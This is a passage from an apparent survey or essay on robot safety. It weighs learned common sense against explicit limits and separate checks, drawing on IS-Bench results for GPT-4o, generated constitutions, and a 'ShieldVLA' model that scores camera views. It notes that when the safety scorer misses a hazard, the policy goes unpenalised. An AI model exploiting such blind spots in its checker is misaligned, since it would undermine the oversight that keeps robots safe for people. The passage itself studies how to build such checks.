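One view is that models trained on human text, images and demonstrations will supply the limits that people leave unstated. Nobody can list every object a robot should not put on a stove, and RT-2's choice of an energy drink shows that a model can use knowledge that was not in its robot data. The opposing view is that a robot needs explicit limits and a separate check, because a policy's learned behaviour is not guaranteed. *ARC* adds that testing the model cannot establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

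In IS-Bench, stating the conditions in the prompt doubled GPT-4o's rate of safe success, which supports making them explicit. GPT-4o still broke a condition in about 11% of the tasks it completed when the prompt stated them all, which supports checking for violations as well. But someone has to know the conditions before they can be stated, and learned common sense is supposed to solve that problem.

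The way Lu and colleagues built IS-Bench suggests a partial answer. They had GPT-4o propose the safety principles and write the conditions, and people then removed unsuitable principles and verified that the tasks were solvable. When GPT-4o had to notice the risks itself while planning, it satisfied all the relevant conditions in only a third of tasks. It could evidently write many sensible rules that it did not reliably apply. A developer can therefore use a model's common sense to draft rules for a particular kitchen, have a person review them, and use a separate program to check the robot against them. Sermanet and colleagues make a similar argument for their generated constitutions, which people can read and change.

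*ShieldVLA* also relies on learned common sense for its explicit costs. A vision-language model uses a written rubric to score the safety of what the camera shows, so people don't have to label each step. If that model fails to detect the stain on the plate, the cost is zero and the policy is not penalized for failing to wipe the plate first.
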